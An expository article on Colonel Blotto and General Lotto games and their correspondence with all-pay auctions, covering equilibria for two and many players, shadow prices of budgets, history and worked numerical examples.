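# Colonel Blotto games and all-pay auctions: how they are connected, with two players and with many

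## What are a Colonel Blotto game and an all-pay auction?

In a Colonel Blotto game, each player divides a fixed amount of some resource among several contests without seeing how the others divide theirs. Whoever commits the most to a contest wins it. The name comes from a military puzzle about a colonel and an enemy who send troops to capture hills. Economists and political scientists use the game to model parties that spread campaign money over districts, or companies that spread research budgets over possible drugs.

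An all-pay auction models competition for a single prize. The highest bidder wins the prize, and every bidder pays their bid, including the losers. Lobbying is a common example, since lobbyists do not get their money back if their cause fails.

### Rules and payoffs

Let k be the number of players and n the number of contests. In the Blotto game, player i has a budget Bᵢ and chooses n nonnegative bids that add up to at most Bᵢ. Contest j has a value vⱼ, which in the standard form is the same for every player. The highest bidder wins all of it, and players who tie for the highest bid share it equally. A player's payoff is the total value they win. Unspent budget is worth nothing, so nobody gains by holding any back. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) uses this definition for any number of players, and k = 2 gives the classic game.

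Splitting ties equally is a convention that is harmless for most purposes. With two players, the choice of tie-breaking rule matters mainly when one budget is much larger than the other. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) point out in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* that a badly chosen rule can then leave the game with only approximate equilibria.

The standard reference for the all-pay auction is Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), *The all-pay auction with complete information*. "Complete information" means that all bidders know what the prize is worth to each of them. Bids have no upper limit. A bidder who values the prize at v and bids x gets v − x by winning and −x by losing. If m bidders tie for the highest bid, each has an expected payoff of v/m − x.

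The two models can be compared by supposing that n all-pay auctions are held at once and each bidder adds up the results. The auctions are then independent of one another. In *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) state as a lemma for two players that if both winnings and costs add up across contests, a player does best by treating each contest separately. A budget links the contests, because a unit bid in one can't be bid in the others.

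### Three equal contests

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1 to divide among three contests worth 1 each. If Alice bids 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Bob can win the last two contests by bidding 0, 0.55 and 0.45. But Alice can then win the first two by bidding 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Bob can beat that bid too, and so on without end.

The same trick works against every fixed allocation. A player can give up one contest in which the opponent has bid something and use the amount saved to bid slightly more than the opponent in the other two. Each player can therefore win at least 2 against any allocation known in advance. Since the three contests are worth only 3 in total, at least one player is always winning less than 2 and has a reason to change.

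A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The argument above shows that this game has none in fixed allocations. Kovenock and Roberson note in their survey that with two players and three or more equal contests, a fixed equilibrium exists only if one budget is at least n times the other, so that the richer player can outbid the poorer one everywhere. With more players, one can exist even when budgets are equal. Suppose three players with equal budgets face three contests worth 1 each, and each player puts everything into a different contest and wins it. A player who moves the whole budget to a rival's contest gets 1/2 from the tie there and 1/3 from the contest left behind, where all three now bid zero. The total is 5/6, which is less than 1, so no player gains by moving.

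Alice and Bob have to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, from which the player draws one allocation to play. Suppose Bob randomises so that his bid in each contest, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2/3. Then a bid of x by Alice beats his with probability 1.5x if x is at most 2/3, and with certainty if x is higher. Her three bids sum to at most 1, so her expected winnings are at most 1.5. If she randomises in the same way, each player's expected winnings are exactly 1.5. Neither can do better, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

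With two players, one player's gain is the other's loss, so every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that payoff whatever the opponent does, which is why Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it a "security strategy". This guarantee need not hold with three players, because one rival's mistake can benefit the other rival.

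### Marginal and joint distributions

Bob's recipe describes his bids one contest at a time. The probability distribution of a player's bid in a single contest is called a marginal distribution. The joint distribution describes all the bids together, including how a high bid in one contest is paired with lower bids in the others. Many joint distributions can have the same marginals, and some of them produce bids that add up to more than the budget. If Bob drew three independent numbers between 0 and 2/3, every marginal would be right and his bids would add up to 1 on average, but they would exceed his budget half the time.

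Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, found a geometric way to stay within the budget. Bob starts with an equilateral triangle, with one side for each contest, and places a hemisphere over its inscribed circle. He picks a point uniformly at random on the hemisphere's surface and projects it straight down onto the triangle. He then bids in each contest in proportion to the distance from the projected point to that contest's side. The three distances always add up to the triangle's height, so he spends exactly his budget. Equally thick slices of a sphere have equal surface area, so each distance is uniform between 0 and the circle's diameter. The diameter is two thirds of the triangle's height, so each bid is uniform between 0 and 2/3.

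There are many other solutions. Gross and Wagner also spread the probability over a regular hexagon inside the triangle, with none at the centre and steadily more towards the edge, which gave the same marginals. They then replaced the hexagon with six smaller ones, and each of those with six more, until the total area was as small as they liked. Weinstein (2012), in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, used only a one-dimensional set of allocations. These strategies produce very different patterns of bids over many rounds, but each is an equilibrium strategy and wins 1.5 on average.

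They are interchangeable because expected winnings depend only on the marginals. The payoff is a sum over contests, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms are correlated. Write Fᵢⱼ(x) for the probability that player i bids at most x in contest j, and Gᵢⱼ(x) for the product of the same probabilities for all of i's rivals. Players draw their bids independently of one another, so, leaving ties aside, Gᵢⱼ(x) is the chance that a bid of x wins contest j. Then

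expected winnings of player i = Σⱼ vⱼ ∫ Gᵢⱼ(x) dFᵢⱼ(x).

The formula does not involve the joint distribution of the bids. Roberson used this in *The Colonel Blotto game*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, to split a player's problem into two steps. The first is to find the best marginals, and the second is to find a coupling, which is a way to draw the bids together, that has those marginals and keeps the total of the bids within the budget.

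The result depends on players caring about the total value they win. In the example above, it would make no difference if they cared only about winning a majority of the contests, because each player wins either one contest or two, ties aside, so the expected number won is 1 plus the probability of winning a majority. Young (1978) makes this observation in *A Tactical Lobbying Game* and shows that the two objectives are not equivalent in other cases. For example, if two lobbyists with equal budgets compete for a vote in which one voter has a veto but cannot pass the measure alone, the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

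### The General Lotto game

A General Lotto game has the same contests, values and payoffs as a Blotto game, but a player's total bid has to stay within the budget only on average. Bob's three independent draws are therefore allowed in Lotto, though not in Blotto. The average total and the expected winnings depend only on the marginals, so the joint distribution doesn't matter, which makes Lotto much easier to solve.

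Every Blotto strategy is also a Lotto strategy, because bids that never exceed the budget do not exceed it on average. If each player in a Lotto equilibrium can find a joint distribution of bids that has the equilibrium marginals and never exceeds the budget, these distributions also form a Blotto equilibrium. No player can gain by deviating, because every deviation allowed in Blotto is also allowed in Lotto. Boix-Adserà and colleagues build their many-player results on this step.

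The converse does not hold. With two players, a single contest and a budget of 1 each, both Blotto players bid their whole budget. In the Lotto equilibrium, each player's bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so it exceeds the budget with probability one half.

### History

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921, in a note that also gave an early account of mixed strategies. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reports that Borel doubted a player with many strategies could always find a mixture that was safe against every opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a mixture always exists in two-player games with finitely many strategies. Most accounts credit Borel and Jean Ville with solving the game of three equal contests and equal budgets in 1938. Paarporn and Marden instead credit Borel's 1921 note. According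 to Kjeldsen, that note worked out the case of three pure strategies, which is different from three contests, so the later date looks safer. In 1950 Gross and Wagner solved the game with two contests for any budgets, in a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND. For equal budgets, they also solved three contests of any values and any number of contests of equal value.

The game with unequal budgets and three or more contests then went unsolved for more than half a century, until Roberson solved it for equally valuable contests in 2006. The case where budgets and values both differ still had only partial solutions when Boix-Adserà and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020. Even less was known about games with more than two players. In 1993, Roger Myerson wanted to compare electoral systems using a Blotto game with many candidates, but he required budgets to hold only on average because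 joint distributions with a fixed total were too hard to construct. Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave the first general treatment of many-player games with hard budgets, assuming the budgets are equal. They found equilibria for any number of players k if the contests can be sorted into k groups of equal total value, and for three players whenever no contest is worth more than a third of the total.

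### The correspondence

In many Blotto games, players in equilibrium bid in each contest as if it were a separate all-pay auction. They pay nothing for bids within their budget, but each unit they use in one contest is unavailable for the others. The value of that lost opportunity, called the shadow price of the budget, acts like the payment in an all-pay auction.

In Alice and Bob's game, each extra unit that Alice bids against Bob's equilibrium strategy wins her 1.5 contests on average, as long as no single bid exceeds 2/3. So a contest is worth 2/3 of a unit of budget to her. The matching all-pay auction has two bidders who both value the prize at 2/3. If one bids uniformly between 0 and 2/3 and the other bids x in that range, the other's chance of winning is 1.5x, and the expected prize is 2/3 × 1.5x = x, which equals the cost of the bid. Every bid in that range breaks even on average,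 and higher bids lose money. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid uniformly between 0 and 2/3, and these bid distributions are the same as the Blotto marginals.

The match extends to unequal budgets, A for the richer player and B for the poorer, when there are n equally valuable contests and n is at least 3. Kovenock and Roberson report in their survey that when B is more than 2/n of A, Roberson's equilibrium marginals are the same as those in n independent all-pay auctions without budgets. The prize in each auction is worth 2A/n to the poorer player and A/B times as much to the richer one, so a larger budget corresponds to a higher valuation.

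The distribution of bids is the same in both games, so each player's chance of winning a contest is also the same. The payoffs differ. Alice and Bob each expect to win 1.5 contests, while the two bidders in the matching auction pay, on average, as much as they win.

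## How do bidders behave in a single all-pay auction, with two bidders and with many?

The auction that matches Alice and Bob's game has two bidders who value the prize equally. If the players' budgets are unequal, the bidders' values are too, and adding players to the game adds bidders to the auction. Economists have solved all of these cases for bidders who know each other's values.

A bidder's "value" in these models can be high because they want the prize more or because bidding costs them less. Suppose winning is worth W to a bidder and each unit they bid costs them c. A bid of x gives them W − cx if they win and −cx if they lose. Dividing both payoffs by c does not change which bids are best, so Baye and colleagues treat this bidder as one who values the prize at W/c and pays 1 per unit.

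As in the Blotto game with three equal contests, fixed bids do not form an equilibrium. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) shows this case by case. Anyone who makes a positive bid below the highest is sure to lose and would do better to bid zero. If only one bidder makes a positive bid, they could win with a smaller one. If several tie for the highest positive bid, each would gain by bidding slightly more, or by dropping out if the bid has reached their value. If everyone bids zero, any bidder could win the prize with a tiny bid.

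### Two bidders

Let the weaker bidder value the prize at vA and the stronger bidder at vB, with vA at most vB. Both have to randomise their bids.

Neither bidder puts positive probability on any single bid above zero. If one did, the other would stop bidding just below it, since a slightly higher bid would win much more often. The first bidder could then bid a little less and win just as often. The bids also leave no gaps. If one bidder avoided some range of bids, the other would avoid it too, because a bid at the bottom of the range would win just as often. Whoever bid just above the gap could then save money by bidding at the bottom of it. So both bidders spread their bids over the same range, from zero up to some highest bid t.

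The two bidders can't both bid zero with positive probability, because either could then break the tie with a tiny bid. So at least one bidder faces a rival who almost never bids zero. A bid close to zero earns that bidder almost nothing, and since every bid they use must earn the same, their expected payoff is zero. A bid of t always wins, so the two payoffs are vA − t and vB − t. One of these is zero and neither can be negative, so t = vA. The weaker bidder's expected payoff is 0 and the stronger bidder's is vB − vA.

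The bid distributions follow from the fact that each bidder must be indifferent between all bids from 0 to vA. Write FA(x) and FB(x) for the probabilities that the weaker and the stronger bidder bid at most x. Then

vB · FA(x) − x = vB − vA, so FA(x) = 1 − (vA − x)/vB,

vA · FB(x) − x = 0, so FB(x) = x/vA.

The weaker bidder bids zero with probability 1 − vA/vB, as setting x = 0 in the first line shows. Otherwise they bid uniformly between 0 and vA, as the stronger bidder always does.

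When two bidders value the prize at 8/3 and 2, the stronger bidder, who values it more, bids uniformly between 0 and 2, paying 1 on average. The weaker bidder bids zero a quarter of the time and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range, paying 3/4 on average. The stronger bidder wins with probability 5/8, so they collect 5/3 on average and keep 2/3 after paying. The weaker bidder wins with probability 3/8, so they collect 3/4 on average, which equals their average payment. By Roberson's result, this auction matches a Blotto game with four equal contests and budgets of 4 and 3. Average bids of 1 and 3/4 in each of the four contests use up both budgets.

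Each bidder's distribution of bids must make the other bidder indifferent among the bids they might make. So if the stronger bidder's value rises from 8/3 to 4, the stronger bidder's bids do not change, but the weaker bidder bids zero half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Expected total spending falls from 1.75 to 1.5, even though one bidder now values the prize more.

If the weaker bidder values the prize at vA and the stronger at vB, they spend vA(vA + vB)/(2vB) in total on average. Baye and colleagues explain in their 1990 working paper that both bid vA/2 on average when they bid above zero, but the weaker bidder does so only with probability vA/vB. Kovenock and Roberson note that if the weaker bidder's value rises and the stronger bidder's falls towards it, both spend more and the stronger bidder's payoff shrinks.

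This is the only equilibrium with two bidders. The equilibrium is also unique when each bidder's value is private and independent of the other's. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, 2026) gives a formula for it.

### Many equal bidders

Now let k bidders all value the prize at v, and suppose that they all use the same distribution F. A bid of x wins if all k − 1 rivals bid less, which happens with probability F(x)ᵏ⁻¹. Nobody bids exactly zero with positive probability, since everyone would then want to break the tie. A bid close to zero therefore almost never wins, and the expected payoff is zero throughout:

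v · F(x)ᵏ⁻¹ − x = 0, so F(x) = (x/v)^(1/(k−1)) for x between 0 and v.

Each bidder wins with probability 1/k and so collects v/k on average. Since bidders break even on average, each one's average bid is also v/k, and the k bids add up to v on average. The table shows the case where the prize is worth 1.

| Bidders | F(x) | Average bid | Median bid | Chance of bidding more than 1/2 | Average highest bid |
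|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 3 | √x | 0.33 | 0.25 | 29% | 0.60 |
| 10 | x^(1/9) | 0.1 | 0.002 | 7% | 0.53 |

With ten bidders, each bids less than 0.2% of the prize's value half the time and makes a large bid only occasionally. The highest bid still averages more than half the prize's value.

Hillman and Samet cared about the total of the bids because of a debate over lobbying. If people compete for a monopoly or another political favour, the resources they spend may be a cost to society. Economists had usually assumed that this spending equals the value of the favour because many people are free to compete for it. In the all-pay auction, total spending equals the value of the prize on average even with only two equal bidders.

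The result depends on the rules and on the bidders' attitude to risk. Risk-averse bidders spend less. Spending also falls if there is a minimum bid and nobody gets the prize when nobody bids. Suppose three bidders value the prize at 1 and the minimum bid is 1/4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each stays out with probability 1/2 and otherwise bids between 1/4 and 1, with F(x) = √x in that range. All three stay out with probability 1/8, so someone wins the prize with probability 7/8. The bids also add up to 7/8 on average, so the bidders still break even.

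### Free thresholds

With three or more equal bidders, one can behave as if there were a minimum bid even when the rules set none. Suppose three bidders each value the prize at 1 and there is no minimum bid. Let bidder 3 bid zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise bid between 1/4 and 1, as before. Bidders 1 and 2 use F(x) = 2x for bids up to 1/4 and F(x) = √x above that.

Baye and colleagues use this example. If bidder 1 bids x below 1/4, they beat bidder 2 with probability 2x and bidder 3 with probability 1/2, so they win with probability x and break even. Above 1/4, each of the three bids at most x with probability √x, so a bid of x again wins with probability x. If bidder 3 bid 1/8, each rival would bid less than that only a quarter of the time, so bidder 3 would pay 1/8 to win with probability 1/16. Bidders 1 and 2 make fewer very low bids than they would in the symmetric equilibrium,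 which keeps bidder 3 from making positive bids below 1/4.

Bidder 3 can start at any threshold b between 0 and 1, not just 1/4, by bidding zero with probability √b, and the other two can adjust their low bids to match. At b = 0 this is the symmetric equilibrium. At b = 1, bidder 3 always bids zero and the other two play the two-bidder equilibrium. Hillman and Samet knew about both extremes, but they claimed that in every asymmetric equilibrium some bidders sit out completely and the others all bid alike. The equilibria with b strictly between 0 and 1 are counterexamples.

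Baye and colleagues describe the full set of equilibria in their first theorem. Suppose m bidders share the highest value v:

- If m is 2, there is only one equilibrium, in which those two bid uniformly between 0 and v.
- If m is 3 or more, there is one symmetric equilibrium and a continuum of asymmetric ones. At least two of the m bidders spread their bids over the whole range from 0 to v. Each of the others has a threshold bᵢ, which can be any nonnegative number. They spread their positive bids between bᵢ and v, and they bid zero with positive probability if bᵢ is above zero. A bidder whose threshold is v or more always bids zero.
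- Bidders with lower values always bid zero.
- Every bidder's expected payoff is zero, and the bids add up to v on average, in every equilibrium.

A bidder who bids above their threshold spreads those bids over the whole range from the threshold to v. Suppose instead that bidder A stopped at some point while bidder B, with the same value, carried on. A bid just above that point would win more often for A than for B, because A would beat any lower bids B makes in that range, while B would have no bids of A's to beat there. B breaks even on such a bid, so A could profit by making it.

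The distributions come from a single equation. At a bid of x, let j be the number of bidders whose thresholds are at or below x, and let Q be the product of the other bidders' probabilities of bidding zero, or 1 if there are no others. Bidders with lower values can be ignored. The j active bidders all have the same F(x), and

F(x)ʲ⁻¹ · Q = x/v.

For example, suppose four bidders value the prize at 1, and two of them have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.512. Above 0.512, all four are active and F(x) is the cube root of x, so the bidder with the higher threshold bids zero with probability 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.512, three bidders are active and F(x)² × 0.8 = x, so the bidder with the lower threshold bids zero with probability 0.5. Below 0.2, only the other two are active, and F(x) = 2.5x. The average bids add up to 1: about 0.30 for each of these two, 0.25 for the bidder with the threshold of 0.2,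 and 0.15 for the bidder with the threshold of 0.512.

Bidders' thresholds affect who wins and who pays, but not payoffs or total spending. The auction itself doesn't determine which of the possible thresholds bidders use, and Baye and colleagues call this multiplicity troublesome for predicting behaviour. In models such as the one in *Multiplayer General Lotto game* (2024), budgets can rule out some of these thresholds, because a player's threshold affects how much they spend on average.

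### When only the top two bid

There is a continuum of equilibria only if the second- and third-highest values are exactly equal. If three bidders have values of 1, 1 and 0.99, the third always bids zero and the equilibrium is unique. The same is true when all the values differ. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studied this case and used it to explain why few people take part in some political contests and why they spend little compared with what is at stake.

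If the values are v₁ > v₂ > v₃ and so on, the top two bidders play the two-bidder equilibrium and everyone else always bids zero. For example, suppose a third bidder with a value of 1.9 joins the auction with values 8/3 and 2 and bids 1. They beat the strongest bidder with probability 1/2 and the second strongest with probability 5/8, so they win with probability 5/16. That chance is worth about 0.59 to them, which is less than the 1 they pay.

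Baye and colleagues also proved that no other equilibrium exists. Suppose the third bidder made positive bids, up to some highest bid s. The second bidder would be more likely to win with a bid of s than the third, because s always beats the third bidder but does not always beat the second. Yet the second bidder only breaks even at s, so the third bidder, who has a worse chance of winning and values the prize less, must lose money.

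The third value therefore has no effect on the outcome, however close it is to the second. The auction with values 8/3, 2 and 1.9 has the same winners and spending as the auction with values 8/3 and 2.

### One strong bidder and several tied for second

When bidders tie for the second-highest valuation, there is again a continuum of equilibria. The second theorem of Baye and colleagues shows that any number of the tied bidders can be active, contrary to Hillman's claim in a 1988 book that only two bidders would be active in this case too.

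Suppose v₁ > v₂, and at least two bidders share the value v₂. The strongest bidder spreads their bids over the whole range from 0 to v₂. Each bidder with value v₂ bids zero with positive probability, and the product of these probabilities is always 1 − v₂/v₁. Their thresholds are again free, except that at least one must be zero. Bidders with values below v₂ always bid zero. The strongest bidder has an expected payoff of v₁ − v₂, and everyone else has an expected payoff of zero.

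Total spending now depends on which equilibrium the bidders play. If E₁ is the strongest bidder's average bid, the average total is

(v₂/v₁) · v₂ + (1 − v₂/v₁) · E₁.

This follows from the payoffs. The strongest bidder's payoff is v₁ − v₂, so their chance of winning must be (v₁ − v₂ + E₁)/v₁. The others win the rest of the time and break even, so they spend v₂(v₂ − E₁)/v₁ between them. Adding E₁ gives the formula.

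The total is highest when only one of the tied bidders is active and lowest when they all behave alike. A tied bidder who is active at every level must win with probability x/v₂ when bidding x. If other tied bidders are active too, a bid of x must also beat theirs, so it can win with the same probability only if the strongest bidder bids less. The table shows three equilibria that Baye and colleagues work out for values of 2, 1 and 1.

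| Bidder 3's threshold | Chance that bidder 2 bids zero | Chance that bidder 3 bids zero | Strongest bidder's average bid | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% | 0.448 | 0.724 |
| 1/2 | 58% | 87% | 0.457 | 0.728 |
| 1 (never bids) | 50% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.750 |

The differences are small here and stay fairly small with more bidders. If all the bidders with a value of 1 behave alike, the total falls towards the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, as their number grows without limit.

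Baye and colleagues apply this to firms that lobby for a monopoly against a consumer group. Each firm wants the monopoly profit, but the consumer group values winning more, because under a monopoly consumers would lose that profit plus the benefit of the sales the monopoly prevents. A regulator who keeps the lobbying money does best if only one firm lobbies. If only part of the spending is wasted, society also does best with one firm lobbying, because the consumer group wins more often when it faces only one. If all the spending is wasted, the expected social cost equals the monopoly profit in every equilibrium.

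A seller can sometimes collect more by excluding the strongest bidder. If three bidders value the prize at 8/3, 2 and 2, they spend at most 1.75 in total on average. Without the strongest bidder, the other two spend a total of 2 on average. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) suggest that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible may exclude the lobbyists who value the prize most.

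This advice assumes that the highest bid must win. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, instead let the strongest bidder take part but require them to win by a set margin, smaller than the gap between the top two values. The strongest bidder adds the margin to every bid, and nobody's chance of winning changes. When only the bidders who value the prize at 8/3 and 2 take part, a margin just under 2/3 raises average spending from 1.75 to almost 2.42, which is more than the seller gets by excluding the strongest bidder.

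## Why does a fixed budget act like a price on bids?

Every unit that a Blotto player bids in one contest reduces their winnings elsewhere, at a rate equal to the shadow price λ of their budget. If we know both players' shadow prices, we can solve each contest as a separate auction. The budgets determine the shadow prices.

Roberson used this connection to solve the Blotto game with unequal budgets in 2006. Kovenock and Roberson generalized it to contests of any value and players who disagree about the values, in a 2015 working paper that was published in *Economic Theory* in 2021. The argument is easiest to follow in the General Lotto game, where players have to keep to their budgets only on average.

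### Trading budget at a fixed price

Let A be the poorer player, with budget XA, and B the richer one, with budget XB. For now they agree on the value vⱼ of each contest, and the values add up to 1, so a player's payoff is a share of the total. Given B's bids, A chooses marginal distributions to maximise

Σⱼ vⱼ ∫ FBⱼ(x) dFAⱼ(x), subject to Σⱼ ∫ x dFAⱼ(x) ≤ XA.

Suppose that A could also buy more budget, or sell part of it, at a price of λA per unit. The price is in the same units as A's winnings. A would then maximise

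Σⱼ ∫ [vⱼ FBⱼ(x) − λA x] dFAⱼ(x) + λA XA.

A's bids don't affect the last term, which is the value of the budget A starts with. A would buy more budget if the price were very low and sell some if it were very high. At some price in between, A is willing to spend exactly XA. This price is the Lagrange multiplier on A's budget.

A strategy that spends XA and is best when A can trade at this price is also best in the original game, where A can't trade. Suppose it wins W on average, and another strategy wins W′ on average and spends S, which is at most XA. The other strategy is no better when A can trade, so W′ − λA S ≤ W − λA XA. So W′ ≤ W − λA(XA − S) ≤ W.

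The right price exists because extra budget never brings increasing returns in a Lotto game. A player can toss a coin between a strategy that spends 2 on average and one that spends 4. The mixture spends 3 on average and wins the average of what the two strategies win. So if we plot the most A can win against A's budget, the curve never bends upwards. We can therefore draw a straight line that touches the curve at XA and never goes below it, and its slope is the price λA.

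A Blotto player with a hard budget of 3 can't toss this coin, because half the time they would have to spend 4. To handle hard budgets, Roberson and Kvasov (2010), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, put a multiplier on the average budget and treat the need for a coupling as a separate constraint.

### The implicit prize value

Once A can trade budget at a fixed price, nothing links the contests any more, and A can choose the bids in each one separately. A bid of x in contest j gives A a net gain of vⱼ FBⱼ(x) − λA x. A uses only the bids with the highest net gain, so the net gain must be constant over any range of bids that A uses:

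d/dx [vⱼ FBⱼ(x) − λA x] = 0.

Bidding one more unit in any contest therefore adds λA to A's expected winnings. If it added more in one contest than in another, A could gain by moving budget to the contest where it added more. The same condition holds with more than two players in *Multiplayer General Lotto game*.

Dividing by λA gives

d/dx [(vⱼ/λA) FBⱼ(x) − x] = 0.

This is the condition for a bidder in an all-pay auction who values the prize at vⱼ/λA, pays 1 per unit bid and has no budget limit. Roberson and Kvasov call vⱼ/λA the "implicit value of the prize", measured in units of budget. A high shadow price means a low implicit value, because a player with good uses for their budget elsewhere gives up more by bidding in any one contest.

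The same steps apply to B, with a shadow price of λB. In contest j, the two players therefore bid as they would in an all-pay auction where A values the prize at vⱼ/λA and B values it at vⱼ/λB. With two bidders, this auction has only one equilibrium.

### Solving for the shadow prices

The average bids in these auctions have to add up to XA for player A and XB for player B. This gives two equations for the two unknown shadow prices.

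Suppose that λA is at least as high as λB. A is then the weaker bidder in every contest, with the lower implicit value vⱼ/λA. In a single auction, the stronger bidder's average bid is half the weaker bidder's value. The weaker bidder's average bid is that amount times the ratio of the lower value to the higher one, here λB/λA. Adding up the average bids over all contests gives

B's spending: 1/(2λA) = XB, so λA = 1/(2XB),

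A's spending: λB/(2λA²) = XA, so λB = XA/(2XB²).

Since XA is at most XB, λA is indeed at least λB. There is no other solution, because if λB were higher, A would be the stronger bidder everywhere and would spend more than B.

The marginal distributions, for bids between 0 and 2vⱼXB, are

FAⱼ(x) = 1 − XA/XB + (XA/XB) · x/(2vⱼXB),

FBⱼ(x) = x/(2vⱼXB).

A bids zero in each contest with probability 1 − XA/XB. On average, both players spend on each contest in proportion to its value.

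We can check that this is an equilibrium without using any calculus. Against B's bids, a bid of x by A wins contest j with probability x/(2vⱼXB), so it is worth x/(2XB) to A. Each unit of A's budget therefore buys the same 1/(2XB) of the total value, whichever contest A uses it in. A can win at most XA/(2XB). Against A's bids, B wins 1 − XA/XB of the total value from contests where A bids zero. Each unit B spends then adds at most XA/(2XB²), or XA/(2XB) for the whole budget. The payoffs are

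A: XA/(2XB),

B: 1 − XA/(2XB).

These payoffs depend only on the ratio of the budgets and the total value of the contests, which is 1 here, not on the number of contests or their individual values. Paarporn and Marden think this simplicity explains why so many later models build on the Lotto game. Before Kovenock and Roberson's paper, Bell and Cover (1980) had found closely related results in work on investment, as had Sahuguet and Persico (2006) in work on campaign spending.

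The payoff formulas also show what extra budget is worth once the opponent has adjusted to it. A's payoff rises by 1/(2XB) per unit of A's budget, which equals λA, and B's payoff rises at a rate of λB. A's returns stay constant until A's budget reaches B's, but B's returns diminish quickly. If B's budget doubles, an extra unit is worth only a quarter as much.

### Four contests with budgets of 3 and 4

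Suppose A has a budget of 3, B has a budget of 4, and there are four contests, each worth 1/4 of the total. The shadow prices are λA = 1/8 and λB = 3/32. Dividing 1/4 by each gives implicit prize values of 2 for A and 8/3 for B.

These are the values in the two-bidder auction worked out earlier. A bids zero a quarter of the time. A's average bid is 3/4 and B's is 1, so over the four contests their average totals are 3 and 4, which match their budgets. Because the budgets are not too unequal, each player's bids can also be correlated across contests so that their total never exceeds a hard budget.

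A wins 3/8 of the total value, or 1.5 contests on average, and B wins 5/8, or 2.5 contests. In each of the four auctions, A breaks even and B makes 2/3. To get from these payoffs to the ones in the game, we give the players back their budgets and convert units of budget into winnings at the shadow price:

A: 1/8 × (0 + 3) = 3/8,

B: 3/32 × (4 × 2/3 + 4) = 5/8.

On average, A bids nothing in one of the four contests, which Kovenock and Roberson call a "guerrilla warfare" strategy in their survey. B almost always bids something in all four.

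If B's budget rises from 4 to 5, the implicit values rise to 2.5 for A and about 4.17 for B. A then bids zero 40% of the time instead of 25%, and its other bids range up to 2.5 instead of 2. A still spends 3/4 per contest on average, but in fewer and larger bids.

If A's budget rises from 3 to 3.5 instead, B's bids do not change. A's shadow price depends only on B's budget, so A's implicit value is still 2. A uses the extra budget to bid zero less often, only an eighth of the time. This lowers B's implicit value to about 2.29, because B can now win less often with a tiny bid.

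A budget also creates a shadow price under other rules for winning a contest. Kovenock and Roberson's survey describes a game that Lawrence Friedman solved in 1958, in which a player's chance of winning a contest is their share of the two bids. Both players then divide their budgets in proportion to the contests' values and have no need to randomise. If A has a budget of 3 and B has 4, A wins 3/7 of the total value on average, and a small increase in A's budget would add 4/49 of the total value per unit, whichever contest A spent it on. Under this rule, the matching single contest is a lottery rather than an all-pay auction.

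### When the players value contests differently

So far, the players have agreed on what each contest is worth. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) points out that this is often unrealistic. For example, when two firms divide their advertising budgets among several markets, one may value a particular market much more than the other does.

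Let contest j be worth aⱼ to A and bⱼ to B, with each player's values adding up to 1. This scaling is harmless, because doubling all of A's values would double λA and leave A's implicit prize values the same. These are now aⱼ/λA for A and bⱼ/λB for B. A is the stronger bidder in contest j if

aⱼ/bⱼ > λA/λB.

Kovenock and Roberson write γ for the ratio λA/λB. A is the stronger bidder in contests where aⱼ/bⱼ is above γ, and B is the stronger bidder where it is below γ. Where aⱼ/bⱼ equals γ, the two players' implicit values are equal.

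The average bids again follow from the single auction.

| Contest | A's average bid | B's average bid |
|---|---|---|
| aⱼ/bⱼ above γ | bⱼ/(2λB) | λA bⱼ²/(2λB² aⱼ) |
| aⱼ/bⱼ at or below γ | λB aⱼ²/(2λA² bⱼ) | aⱼ/(2λA) |

A's average bids must add up to XA and B's to XB. The ratio of B's total spending to A's depends only on γ, so finding an equilibrium means finding a γ at which this ratio equals XB/XA. Kovenock and Roberson prove that at least one such γ always exists. If the players agree on all the values, the only solution is γ = XB/XA.

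They also prove that every equilibrium of the Lotto game comes from a pair of shadow prices in this way. In equilibrium, neither player can win a contest more often without spending more on it. Each contest is therefore a small Lotto game in equilibrium, with each player's average spending there as their budget. Neither player abandons a contest. If both did, either could win it with a tiny bid, and if only one did, the other could win it for almost nothing and use the savings elsewhere. Because both players spend something on every contest, each small game has only one equilibrium. Each player must also divide their budget so that an extra unit adds the same value in every contest, and that value is the player's shadow price.

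### Five equilibria

When players disagree about the values, more than one pair of shadow prices can balance the same budgets. Kovenock and Roberson give an example in which both players have a budget of 1. With 20 contests, it looks like this:

- A has nine favourites, each worth 0.09 to A and 0.01 to B.
- B has nine favourites, each worth 0.09 to B and 0.01 to A.
- The other two contests are worth 0.05 each to both players.

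Suppose that γ is at least 1 and less than 9. A is then the stronger bidder only in A's favourites. Adding up each player's average bids and multiplying by 2λA gives

A: 0.09γ + 0.11/γ = 2λA,

B: 0.01γ² + 0.19 = 2λA.

Setting the two left-hand sides equal gives γ³ − 9γ² + 19γ − 11 = 0. The solutions are 1, 4 − √5 and 4 + √5, or about 1, 1.764 and 6.236. The players are symmetric, so reversing their roles shows that 1/1.764 and 1/6.236 also work. No other value of γ balances the budgets.

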